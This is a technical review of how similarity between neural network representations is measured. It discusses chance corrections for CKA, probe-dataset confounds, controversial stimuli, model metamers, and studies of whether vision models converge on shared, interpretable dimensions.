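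The width problem arises when a model has many features compared with the number of images, $n$. With enough features, even two sets of random numbers will have some correlations, and CKA adds them up. For two models that each have $d$ noise features of equal variance, CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. Gröger and colleagues contrast this with neighbour overlap, which finds the $k$ images closest to a given image in each model and measures the fraction that the models have in common. Its chance level is $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on the number of features.

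| Images | CKA between two noise models with 1,000 features each | Chance overlap of 10 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.1% |

Real features overlap a great deal, so the inflation is usually smaller than in this table. But it can still make a wide model look more similar to other models than a narrow one does on the same images.

Deeper models can look more alike by chance because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 144.

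Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by shuffling:

1. Compare all the layers and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the order of the images for one model, using the same order in all its layers, and repeat the search.
3. Do this many times, and take the score that only about 5% of the shuffled searches exceed as a threshold $\tau$.
4. Rescale the original score $T$ so that anything at or below the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1.

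$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

For instance, suppose a pair of wide models has a score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, while a pair of narrow models has a score of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.1. The wide pair looks twice as similar before the correction, but the corrected scores are 0.20 for the wide pair and 0.22 for the narrow pair.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 pictures and their captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement. They write that the trend in global measures "largely disappears", which seems slightly strong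 for a correlation that is still 0.45.

Other corrections apply only to CKA. Every image is identical to itself in every model, so the diagonals of two similarity matrices always match to some extent, and with few images and many features the diagonal can dominate the score. Debiased CKA removes this effect. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that shuffling the images barely changes the uncorrected score but does change the debiased one. In experiments on language models, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that uncorrected CKA rose after random noise was added.

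Debiasing can also make systems look less alike than they are. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a popular corrected estimator can give very low scores to two perfectly aligned systems when researchers record only some of their neurons. The paper offers an estimator that corrects for having few neurons as well as few images. The correction for few neurons matters most for brain recordings, since researchers can read every unit of an artificial network.

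Fitting models to the same target before comparing them can also inflate their similarity. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), the distances between 1,854 object images typically had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.5 from one model to another. After researchers transformed each model's features to predict human judgments of which object was the odd one out, the models became much more alike. Part of this similarity comes from the shared human judgments.

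### Shuffling does not remove the effect of the images

A similarity score can pass a shuffling test and still be due to the choice of images. Shuffling estimates how similar two models would look if their activations for the same image were unrelated. But two untrained networks given the same photographs have related activations, because both preserve some of the pixel similarities. Their calibrated score could be well above zero even though neither has learned anything. A unit that detects blue and a unit that detects sky would also pass. Debiased CKA has the same limit because it corrects for the number of images, not their content.

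Gröger and colleagues treat the problem Cui and colleagues raised as separate from their own. A study of vision models therefore needs at least two baselines, one from shuffled images and one from untrained networks. Mahner and colleagues used both in their comparison of 162 models. Properties that always appear together in the images need a different set of images, because a trained model that responds to colour and one that responds to sky would still score as more similar than either baseline.

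Pixel similarity is a less likely explanation when a vision model agrees with a language model, because the language model processes only the caption. But a confound could still produce some agreement. For example, if the vision model groups pictures by their blue and yellow areas and the language model groups captions containing "beach", they would often pick the same neighbours.

### The case for real convergence

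The trend in neighbour overlap is harder to attribute to the probe dataset than any single score is. Gröger and colleagues used the same pictures and captions for all 204 model pairs, so a fixed amount of similarity in the images can't explain why pairs with more capable language models agree more. However, better models may also be better at picking up correlations in the images. Repeating the test with images that lack the obvious correlations would help to show whether this explains the trend.

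Gröger and colleagues describe their result as refining the Platonic hypothesis, not refuting it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the convergence isn't only local. It points out that neighbour overlap measures which images are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly. The two measures therefore differ in more than scale.

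To separate these differences, they link all the images in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links that connects every image with the smallest total length. A tree over $n$ images has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that both models have:

$$S = \frac{|T_X \cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

For unrelated models, the expected share would be $2/n$, or about 0.2% for 1,024 images. After the same calibration that Gröger and colleagues used, the trees still overlapped, and the overlap generally increased with model capacity.

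This is good evidence that the agreement extends beyond one measure, but the tree reflects less global structure than it seems to. It always includes the link from each image to its nearest neighbour, and at most two images can share such a link. At least half of the tree's links therefore join nearest neighbours, so some of the overlap probably repeats the local result. A score for only the remaining links would be more convincing.

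You and colleagues also found that agreement weakened, and its rise with capacity flattened, when they required the lengths of the shared links to match. Low scores at their strictest settings are not very informative, because even at the middle of three settings, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's contribution by more than 99.9%. The flattening is more informative, since it suggests that exact distances don't become much more similar across models as capability increases.

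The way people train models is also a plausible cause of real convergence. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports experiments that varied how much the models' training data and tasks overlapped. Overlap in either generally went with more similar representations, and overlap in both went with the most similar ones. Popular vision models often share training images, so we would expect them to share features too. It would still be unclear whether models trained on unrelated data would converge on the same concepts.

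Similarity scores can also be too low. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a network with four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most to its preferred direction, and the preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. One network might have preferred directions of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another might have directions halfway between those. A simple readout can recover any direction perfectly from either network.

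If we test the two networks with directions of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, their similarity matrices differ. In the first network, each direction activates a different neuron, so the similarity between any two directions is 0. In the second, each direction activates two neurons, and directions 90 degrees apart share one, which gives them a similarity of 0.5. But if we test only with 0 and 180 degrees, the similarity between the two directions is 0 in both networks, so the matrices are identical.

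## Can a probe dataset hide what is peculiar to one model?

Models can also look alike because the probe dataset lacks images that would reveal their differences. This matters most for idiosyncratic features, which one model has and most others lack.

### How a feature goes unseen

A probe dataset can easily hide what is peculiar to one model. In a made-up example, two classifiers decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Model A's dog score is how floppy the animal's ears are, from 0 to 1. Model B uses the same score but adds 0.8 if the photograph contains snow, because many of the dogs in its training photographs were in snow. Both models answer "dog" when the score is above 0.5.

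| Photograph | Floppiness | Snow | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel on a sofa | 0.9 | no | 0.9, dog | 0.9, dog |
| Terrier on a lawn | 0.6 | no | 0.6, dog | 0.6, dog |
| Cat on a lawn | 0.2 | no | 0.2, cat | 0.2, cat |
| Cat on a sofa | 0.1 | no | 0.1, cat | 0.1, cat |
| Cat in the snow | 0.1 | yes | 0.1, cat | 0.9, dog |

None of the first four photographs triggers the snow feature. If the probe dataset contains only these, the two models' scores match exactly, and comparing their scores or answers cannot reveal the feature. If a unit for snow responds weakly to other things, Network Dissection may name the unit after whatever it responds to most strongly after snow. Adding a snowy picture may still not make the models' answers differ. A spaniel in the snow would score 0.9 in model A and 1.7 in model B, so both would answer "dog".

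A feature can also be active on many probe images and still get no name. If the dataset has plenty of snow but no label for it, a snow unit may look uninterpretable. Curve detectors can look uninterpretable for the same reason. Mahner and colleagues found model-specific dimensions that people couldn't interpret. A study that compares models only by their named concepts leaves out such features.

Even a comparison without labels can miss a feature that varies too little over the images. Suppose two models share ten uncorrelated features, each of which is either on or off and is on in half of the images. One model also has an eleventh feature, unrelated to the others and equally strong, which is on in a share $b$ of the images. The simplest version of CKA then gives

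$$\text{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/10}}, \qquad r = 4b(1-b)$$

where $r$ is the variance of the extra feature relative to that of a shared one. If half of the images trigger the extra feature, CKA is 0.95. If 1% of them do, it is 0.9999, which nobody would take as a sign of a difference. Collecting more images of the same kind doesn't help, because the share stays at 1%.

### Images that make classifiers disagree

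Accurate classifiers have little room to disagree on ordinary test images. If two of them are each right 99% of the time, their answers can differ on at most 2% of the images. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore made images on which the models had to disagree:

1. Choose two models and a different target class for each, such as 7 for model A and 3 for model B.
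2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Change the pixels step by step so that each model becomes more confident in its own target and less confident in the other one.
4. Keep the image if its controversiality score reaches 0.75.

For this example, the score is

$$c = \min\{p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\}$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that model A gives to the image containing a 7. Because the score is the smallest of the four numbers, it is high only if both models are confident and contradict each other.

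The researchers did this with nine models that read handwritten digits and seven that classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They then asked people how likely each digit or object was to be in each picture. Thirty people judged 720 controversial digit images and 100 ordinary ones. For the photographs, two groups of 30 people each judged 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones.

Many of the models were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to map images to labels. When two ordinary discriminative models were the targets, the resulting images usually looked meaningless to people, though one model confidently detected a 7 and the other a 3. The models that best predicted people's judgments had also learned what images of each kind look like. No model predicted a person's judgments as well as other people's average judgment did.

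These experiments revealed large differences between models that nearly always agree on normal digits, but they don't identify the features responsible. If model A classifies an image as a 7 and model B classifies it as a 3, at least one of them is wrong, and the cause could be a feature of either model.

It is also unclear how much a disagreement over an image that looks like noise tells us, because a digit classifier has to choose a digit even when there is none. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by searching only among pictures that an image generator can produce. Their four classifiers had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes designed to fool it. Each picture was meant to divide two of these classifiers, which favoured different classes for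 it, such as "lion" and "race car", and people chose between those two classes.

The researchers made 1,008 such pictures and collected ten judgments of each. A person's choice matched the majority view of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people mostly saw the same thing. The four models matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures that targeted them.

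The second result is less striking than it sounds, because the two targeted models always choose opposite answers. A person has to agree with exactly one of them, so the models' average agreement with people has to be 50%. The result does show that none of the four models was clearly closer to people than its rivals. A better test uses pictures that weren't designed to fool the models being tested. Reznik and colleagues tried 17 other adversarially trained models, which agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. That is a real gap, but a smaller one than the first comparison suggests.

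### Images that one model can't tell apart

A model can also be peculiar in which differences it ignores. If it treats a photograph of a dog and a patch of coloured noise as the same thing, a probe dataset of photographs won't show this, because the dataset contains no coloured noise.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made images to test for this. They recorded a model's activations for a natural image at one stage of the network, then changed the pixels of a noise image until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. They call the result a model metamer. Later stages receive only these activations, so the model gives the metamer the same class as the original.

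People sorted metamers from ten standard image models into 16 categories, where guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They did well with metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the originals, but their accuracy fell towards chance at the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Models trained without class labels gave similar results.

Feather and colleagues also showed each model's metamers to the other models, which generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. If all the networks ignored the same differences between images, the other models should have recognised these metamers. The researchers conclude that networks have idiosyncratic invariances, meaning that each ignores some differences that others don't.

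Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, both for people and for other models. This suggests that it removes some of a network's peculiarities instead of replacing them with new ones. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) later matched several models with the same image, switching between the models every few steps. It reports that the images became more recognisable, as we would expect if each model's peculiarities had partly cancelled out.

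A metamer is only one of many images that would produce the same activations, and the search may not sample them evenly. Feather and colleagues say uneven sampling can't explain the gap between people and models. It could still affect which model appears more peculiar, if the search finds strange images more easily in one network than in another.

### Methods that look for differences directly

Made images show that two models differ, but someone still has to work out what the difference is. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, developed a method, RSVC, that looks for concepts that one model has and another lacks:

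1. Collect the images that either model assigns to some class, and cut them into patches.
2. Break each model's activations on these patches down into ten concepts, each with a strength for every patch.
3. Fit a linear regression that uses the second model's activations to predict how strong each of the first model's concepts is.
4. Correlate the predicted strengths with the real ones. A value near 1 means that the second model also has the information, and a value near 0 means that the regression couldn't find it.

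They first tried this on a difference they had created. They trained two ResNet18s on bird photographs, some with a small pink square added. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders (a kind of duck), so it was a useful clue. For the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it didn't help identify the species. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network, and the correlation between that concept and its prediction from the second network was about 0.

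This was possible because every eider in the test images had a pink square. Without the squares, no patch would have triggered the concept, and the two networks would have looked much more alike. The researchers knew what to include in this experiment, but they usually wouldn't know when comparing two real models.

They also compared four pairs of real models. Most concepts were fairly well shared, with correlations above 0.6. One exception was a concept that responds to hands lifting a barbell, which a ResNet-50 uses for the class "barbell". The regression from a small vision transformer predicted this concept poorly, giving values that were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures with people.

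The researchers conclude that the transformer has no feature for hands lifting barbells. The label "hands lifting barbells" is uncertain, though, because many of the pictures also contain the uprights of a squat rack, and the regression underestimated those too. Pictures of people lifting barbells without a rack, and of racks without people, would show which of the two the ResNet-50 responds to. Even though the linear prediction is poor, the transformer may still have the information in an earlier layer or in a form that a linear regression can't use.

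RSVC uses every patch, but many methods show people only the images on which a concept is strongest, and those images can hide a difference between models. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares two versions of a network that classifies the digits 3, 5 and 8, an earlier one with 94% accuracy and a later one with 98%. A standard method produced almost the same top images for both, because both versions recognize the clearest digits easily and differ on the untidy ones.

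Their alternative, RDX, skips the search for each model's concepts. For every image $i$, it ranks all the other images by how close they are to $i$ in each model, and then compares the ranks:

$$G^{ij} = \tanh\left(\gamma \cdot \frac{D_A^{ij} - D_B^{ij}}{\min(D_A^{ij}, D_B^{ij})}\right)$$

Here $D_A^{ij}$ and $D_B^{ij}$ are the ranks of image $j$ in models A and B, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the value levels off. A negative value means images $i$ and $j$ are closer in model A. The division gives the most weight to differences between near neighbours. An image ranked 1st in one model and 101st in the other gives a fraction of size 100, while ranks of 500 and 600 give only 0.2. RDX then groups images that are close together in one model and far apart in the other, and shows people a small grid of images from each group.

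With the digits, this revealed styles of 3, 5 and 8 that the weaker version confused. In another test, the researchers described bird photographs by 112 concept scores, then deleted the score for spotted wings. RDX showed that the shorter description mixed birds with and without spots, while a standard method gave nearly identical pictures for both descriptions.

RDX was also used to compare pairs of models whose differences were not known in advance. On photographs of three kinds of primate, DINOv2 separated tan gibbons from gibbons with white fur on their chins, while its predecessor DINO mixed them. On photographs of maples, a version of CLIP with extra training on nature photographs had a separate group for red maple leaves in autumn colours.

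RDX doesn't need labels, so it can find a difference that nobody has a word for. But it can only group the images it is given, and the researchers chose two to four easily confused classes for each comparison. Images of kitchens would not have revealed a difference in how the models represent gibbons. The researchers also measured success by how often two images in a grid were closer in one model than in the other, which is almost exactly what RDX is designed to find. We would expect RDX to beat methods designed for other purposes on this measure, so the tests with known differences are more convincing.

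Crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several models at once, can be biased toward shared features or toward model-specific ones. Researchers use them mostly on language models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders tend to miss features that only one model has, because a shared feature helps to reconstruct both models' activations. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a common sparsity penalty can make shared features look specific to one model. Neither bias comes from the probe data, so better images wouldn't remove it.

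### Networks with the same output and different insides

Two networks can give the same answer to every possible input and still work very differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel therefore tests everything it can do. Each hidden neuron's activations also form a picture, so the researchers could look at the whole network.

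A network that drew a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked while a program made small changes to the networks that drew them. Researchers then trained a second network, with the same layers but random starting weights, to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the usual training method, and the two skulls looked identical.

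In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures were irregular patchworks, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make one eye wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorted the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a "fractured entangled representation", fractured because the network draws the two halves of the skull separately, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

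No set of inputs could distinguish these networks by their outputs, so matching outputs on a probe dataset, however large, don't show that models have the same features. The networks' activations on the same pixels do reveal the difference here, but in most vision models researchers can't check every neuron's response to every possible input. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that such differences can stay largely hidden in observed data and appear only when someone intervenes, as the researchers did here by changing the weights.

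One objection is that the trained network may have neat features spread across several neurons. Kumar and colleagues looked at combinations of neurons and changed the weights in random directions, and still found disorder in the trained network but not in the other network. They chose which weight changes to show, but they tried to pick representative examples and published all the others.

The larger claim that big models also have fractured internals is much less certain. Kumar and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, supported mainly by inconsistent behaviour in language models and image generators. They acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce more orderly features, since a network that draws only one doesn't need to learn about skulls in general.

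Later experiments suggest that the training method alone doesn't determine how orderly a network's internals are. According to *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), gradient descent can find orderly solutions, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) used vision-language models instead of people to choose which pictures to breed. A network bred this way to draw a skull was less fractured internally than the one Kumar and colleagues had trained, but it wasn't neatly divided into features like eyes and mouths.

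### Do these differences matter on ordinary photographs?

Images designed to make models disagree could exaggerate differences that rarely matter. Suppose two models disagree on one photograph in 10,000. A random set of 1,000 photographs has about a 90% chance of containing no disagreement, while the models would disagree on every image in a set of 1,000 controversial ones. Reznik and colleagues selected even more strongly by keeping the three most controversial images from each group of at least eight attempts.

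The choice of images can also change which model performs best. In the experiments by Golan and colleagues, nearly 90% of the pictures were controversial, so these largely determine the overall ranking. The model that best predicted people's judgments across all the digit images did worse than the discriminative models on ordinary digits. On ordinary photographs, the best model was a discriminative one that ranked fourth overall.

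The metamer results also give this worry some support. Across 26 image models, how recognisable a model's metamers were did not correlate significantly with how well it performed on unusual pictures, such as distorted photographs or line drawings. A model can apparently have very strange metamers without doing worse on pictures that people might give it.

The evidence from faces is more mixed. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks with the same architecture but different training. It asked 864 people how different the two faces in a pair looked, and tested how well each network predicted their answers. With random computer-generated faces seen from the front, the six networks did not differ significantly. With controversial pairs of such faces, two did clearly worse than the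 other four.

When the faces also varied in pose, even random pairs revealed some differences. Controversial pairs made these differences larger without reversing any significant ones. One gap grew from 0.07 to 0.31 on the researchers' scale. This makes a small difference easier to detect, but 0.31 would overestimate its size on random faces. With photorealistic faces, random pairs alone showed that one network outperformed the other five. So the lack of differences in the first test came at least partly from the plain set of faces.

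Some features peculiar to one model also affect its answers on ordinary photographs. Kondapaneni and colleagues tested this with RSVC by replacing the strengths of one model's concept with those predicted from another model. The first model's answers tended to change when the concept was important to it and the second model predicted it badly. Bad predictions of unimportant concepts made little difference, so a feature can be unique to a model and have almost no effect on its answers.

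How much a difference matters also depends on where people use the model. Golan and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. The classifier would do well on a test set with the same pattern, so this peculiarity would seem harmless, but it could mistake a fox photographed with a phone for a pet.

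Researchers can use generated images to find out whether models differ, but they need random photographs to find out how often the difference matters. Golan and colleagues suggest that researchers can also search large photograph collections for images on which models disagree. If model B in the cat and dog example calls a cat in generated snow a dog, researchers could then collect real photographs of cats in snow, count how many the model gets wrong, and check how common such photographs are where people use it.

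## Do shared concepts survive a change of images?

If separately trained models share a concept, they should still share it when researchers show them different photographs. Mahner and colleagues included such a check in their study of 162 vision models. The check is important because most of their other results come from a single set of photographs.

### Fifty dimensions for each model

The photographs come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object, and the researchers used 12 of each kind. They chose THINGS because it covers a wide range of objects, is not part of the usual training sets, and has brain recordings and human judgments for its pictures. The models included 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. Some were trained to classify images, some to match images with captions, and others without labels.

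The 50 dimensions of each model have to reproduce its similarity matrix, which Mahner and colleagues computed from the second-to-last layer:

$$S_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{50} W_{ik}\,W_{jk}$$

Here $W_{ik}$ is the loading of image $i$ on dimension $k$. Suppose a banana has a loading of 0.7 on a food dimension and 0.5 on a yellow one. A lemon with the same loadings would have a predicted similarity to the banana of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74. A yellow taxi, with 0 on food and 0.5 on yellow, would get 0.25. The method adjusts the loadings until the predicted similarities are as close as possible to the real ones. Because the result depends on random starting values, the researchers ran the method five times and kept the run that agreed best with the others.

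The researchers also matched each dimension to its best partner without requiring one-to-one pairs. Under this rule, 43% of the possible partners were never matched, while others were matched to several dimensions. The universality scores from the two rules correlated at 0.978, so the matching rule hardly affects the results. The researchers corrected for chance in the same way as Gröger and colleagues, using 1,000 shuffles.

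The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores from 0.0003 to 0.54. The median score between two runs on the same model was 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached only 64% of this ceiling. The ceiling is high because both runs use the same trained network, and two separately trained copies would probably match less closely. Each score is an average over 161 other models, so 0.54 could mean an excellent match in about two thirds of them and none in the rest, or a looser match in nearly all of them.

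### What people saw in the dimensions

To find out what the dimensions contain, Mahner and colleagues sorted them into 1,059 clusters and had people label one dimension from each. Raters found no common property in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% showed a common kind of object or concept, with or without a common appearance.

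A dimension showing prepared food had a universality of 0.30, and another showing green plants had 0.29. A dimension of round, dial-like objects scored 0.15, and a mixture with no obvious theme scored 0.01.

Some of the "uninterpretable" dimensions may still have a meaning. When most raters considered a dimension visual, those who disagreed most often chose "neither". The researchers note that dimensions with low universality often reflect subtle textures, which can be hard to recognize. The display may also have hidden narrow concepts, because each grid of 64 pictures included at most one picture of each kind of object, so the grid for a dimension specific to violins would have shown only one violin.

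The dimensions that people couldn't interpret were no less important to the models. Removing a universal dimension worsened the reconstruction of a similarity matrix about as much as removing a model-specific one, and the correlation between universality and this loss was 0.01. A list of only the shared, nameable dimensions would therefore leave out a large part of how each model arranges the images.

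Many of the models were classifiers, so using their second-to-last layer could have favoured object categories. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, with new ratings of 2,098 dimensions.

| Position in the network | Average universality | Correlation of universality with semantic ratings | Correlation of universality with interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
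| Early | 0.377 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Middle | 0.349 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Late | 0.243 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Second-to-last layer | 0.196 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

More universal dimensions were easier to interpret at every depth, so this result doesn't depend on the choice of layer. But average universality was highest in the early layers, where raters labelled only 3% of the dimensions as purely semantic and another 14% as both semantic and visual. The claim that models converge on concepts therefore applies mainly to the later layers. (The averages are only roughly comparable, because the researchers scored each depth against the same depth in other models.)

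### Untrained networks agree with each other too

To see how much agreement arises without learning, Mahner and colleagues ran the same analysis on random noise, the images' pixels, and untrained versions of 79 architectures.

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
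| Pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

The second and third rows are good evidence that training matters. Untrained networks received the same photographs, but their dimensions hardly matched those of trained models, so the images alone can't explain what the trained models share.

The untrained networks in the last row had about the same universality as the trained models, so a score of 0.2 doesn't show that models have learned anything. To conclude that they have, we also need to know that their shared dimensions differ from the ones that untrained networks share. The comparison between the first and last rows is rough, though, because the trained models differ in task and training data as well as architecture.

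These baselines don't rule out that trained models share hundreds of learned features and that the probe images determine which of them appear among the 50 dimensions. To test this, we need to change the images and keep the same trained models.

### The check with ObjectNet

Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis with ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered real-world scenes and from varied viewpoints and rotations, whereas the THINGS pictures centre on a single object. They recomputed the dimensions and universality scores, then ranked each model by the average of its 50 scores. This ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the THINGS ranking. They take this result, together with two checks that varied the set of models, as confirmation that universality is "a stable property of how models organize object representations".

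The result supports a narrower conclusion, because the check described in the appendix compares the average universality of whole models, not of individual dimensions. A model's average can stay the same even if all its shared dimensions change. For example, a model could have a high average on both sets of images if it shared dimensions for food, animals and vehicles with most other models on the first set, and dimensions for kitchenware, furniture and clothing on the second.

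A group of unusual models could also account for part of the correlation. The 162 models include 25 networks from the Taskonomy project, which had low universality on THINGS. If those 25 ranked lowest both times and the other 137 were in unrelated orders, the correlation would still be about 0.39. A correlation calculated without the 25 would be more informative about ordinary classifiers and caption-trained models.

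Comparing the dimensions themselves takes an extra step. A dimension is a list of loadings for particular photographs, so a dimension from THINGS and one from ObjectNet have no entries in common. For the food dimension, one could:

1. Fit a regression that predicts its loadings from the model's activations on THINGS.
2. Use this regression to predict loadings for the ObjectNet images.
3. Check whether one of the model's ObjectNet dimensions matches the predictions.
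4. Check whether that dimension is also universal.

The researchers have published the dimensions of all 162 models for both image sets, so others could do this after recomputing the models' activations. A food dimension might fail at the third step because the new images show little food. It would be useful to separate such cases, where the images cause the failure, from those where plenty of food is visible but the models no longer represent it similarly.

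### Do twelve pictures of each object favour categories?

THINGS has a very regular design, which could encourage dimensions that follow object categories. Mahner and colleagues measured how closely a dimension follows them with a score called category consistency:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{SS}_{\text{between}}}{\text{SS}_{\text{total}}}$$

Category consistency is the share of the total variation in a dimension's loadings that is due to differences between the averages of the 1,854 categories. It is 1 if all 12 pictures within each category have the same loading. Category consistency had a correlation of 0.63 with universality. About 78% of the variation was between categories in the most universal tenth of the dimensions, compared with about 29% in the least universal tenth.

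Chance doesn't explain these numbers. With 12 pictures in each of 1,854 categories, random loadings would give an average $\eta^2$ of 1,853/22,247, or about 0.08. With only two pictures per category, the chance level would be about 0.5, so having 12 is an advantage here.

The repeated pictures probably don't have much direct influence on the dimensions either. Each photograph is compared with 22,247 others, of which only 11 (0.05%) are from its own category. A method fitted to the whole similarity matrix gains little from getting those few entries right. And with 50 dimensions for 1,854 categories, most dimensions have to cover many kinds of object.

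The list of categories seems more likely to affect the outcome. A dimension for food can reproduce many entries of the matrix if the list includes many foods. If we replaced most of the foods with tools, the same models might use two dimensions for tools and none for food. The pictures also differ mainly in which object they show, because each is centred on one object. In a set of 22,248 photographs of chairs under different lighting, no dimension could separate food from animals, and the shared dimensions might concern shadows and viewpoints.

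Category consistency describes what a dimension contains, but it can't show whether a different set of images would produce the same kind of dimension. Mahner and colleagues found that models with more universal dimensions predicted brain activity and human judgments better, even after controlling for category consistency. A tendency to group pictures of the same object therefore doesn't fully explain these links.

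Another analysis in the study predicted the dimensions from the meanings of the images' category names and from simple visual measurements, such as brightness, colour and edges, instead of using human ratings. Dimensions that the category meanings predicted better tended to be more universal, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 for two ways of representing meaning. Universality was unrelated to how well the visual measurements predicted a dimension. This supports the raters' judgments, but the visual measurements didn't include depth, pose or three-dimensional shape, so we can't tell from this analysis whether models share those.

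A more direct test would use one picture of each object, or equal numbers of pictures that vary in object, viewpoint, distance and lighting. If the food dimension were still universal, the design of THINGS would be unlikely to explain why.

### Why do depth and edge models score low?

The 25 Taskonomy networks have the same architecture (ResNet-50) and training images, mostly of building interiors, but each learned a different task, such as estimating depth, finding edges, or classifying objects or scenes. When Mahner and colleagues grouped the networks by kind of task, the groups' average universality ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, far below the median of 0.22 for all models. Networks trained on semantic tasks scored highest, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise, scored lowest.

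The researchers attribute the low scores to narrow training tasks, but the photographs could also be a cause. A depth network should respond very differently to a near wall and a far one, but pictures of single objects offer few such contrasts. The 50 dimensions of a depth network might therefore describe its weaker responses to colours and outlines instead of its stronger responses to depth.

The set of models limits the score too. If a dimension for distance matched perfectly across all 25 Taskonomy networks and in no other model, its universality would be 24/161, or about 0.15, regardless of the images. A feature that is necessary for estimating depth can therefore look idiosyncratic when most of the other models classify objects.

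The ObjectNet ranking doesn't settle the question. Even if all 25 networks had moved from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, and the other models had kept their order, the correlation would have been about 0.78, only slightly below the reported 0.81. A more informative test would compare the Taskonomy networks with each other on photographs of rooms and streets, where distance varies widely.

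These networks also complicate the claim that the training objective doesn't explain universality. Within the Taskonomy group, the kind of task accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between networks. The other comparisons showed no statistically reliable effects, but some of them were small. Among ten networks trained without labels, those that learned by comparing images were much more universal than the others, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction.

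The evidence against an effect of size or accuracy is stronger. Universality had a correlation of 0.08 with the number of parameters across all 162 models, and a rank correlation of -0.04 with ImageNet accuracy across 101. Architecture had no significant effect among 64 models trained on the same classification task. The trained networks that classify best are not the most universal. The researchers describe universality as a property that emerges from successful visual learning, but that may be true only when we compare trained with untrained networks.

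### Links to brains and human judgments

Mahner and colleagues suggest that models share certain dimensions because those dimensions reflect the visual world, which also shapes biological vision. They tested this with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. A model's average universality correlated at 0.74 with how well its dimensions predicted the recordings.

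It also correlated at 0.76 with how well the model predicted people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. Predictions using only the more universal half of each model's dimensions were right 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The difference is small but consistent across models.

Both datasets use THINGS pictures, so they don't show that the dimensions would persist with other images. If object photographs highlight food, animals and vehicles in models, they may do the same in monkeys and people. The links to these data still make it less likely that the dimensions are an artefact of the factorisation.

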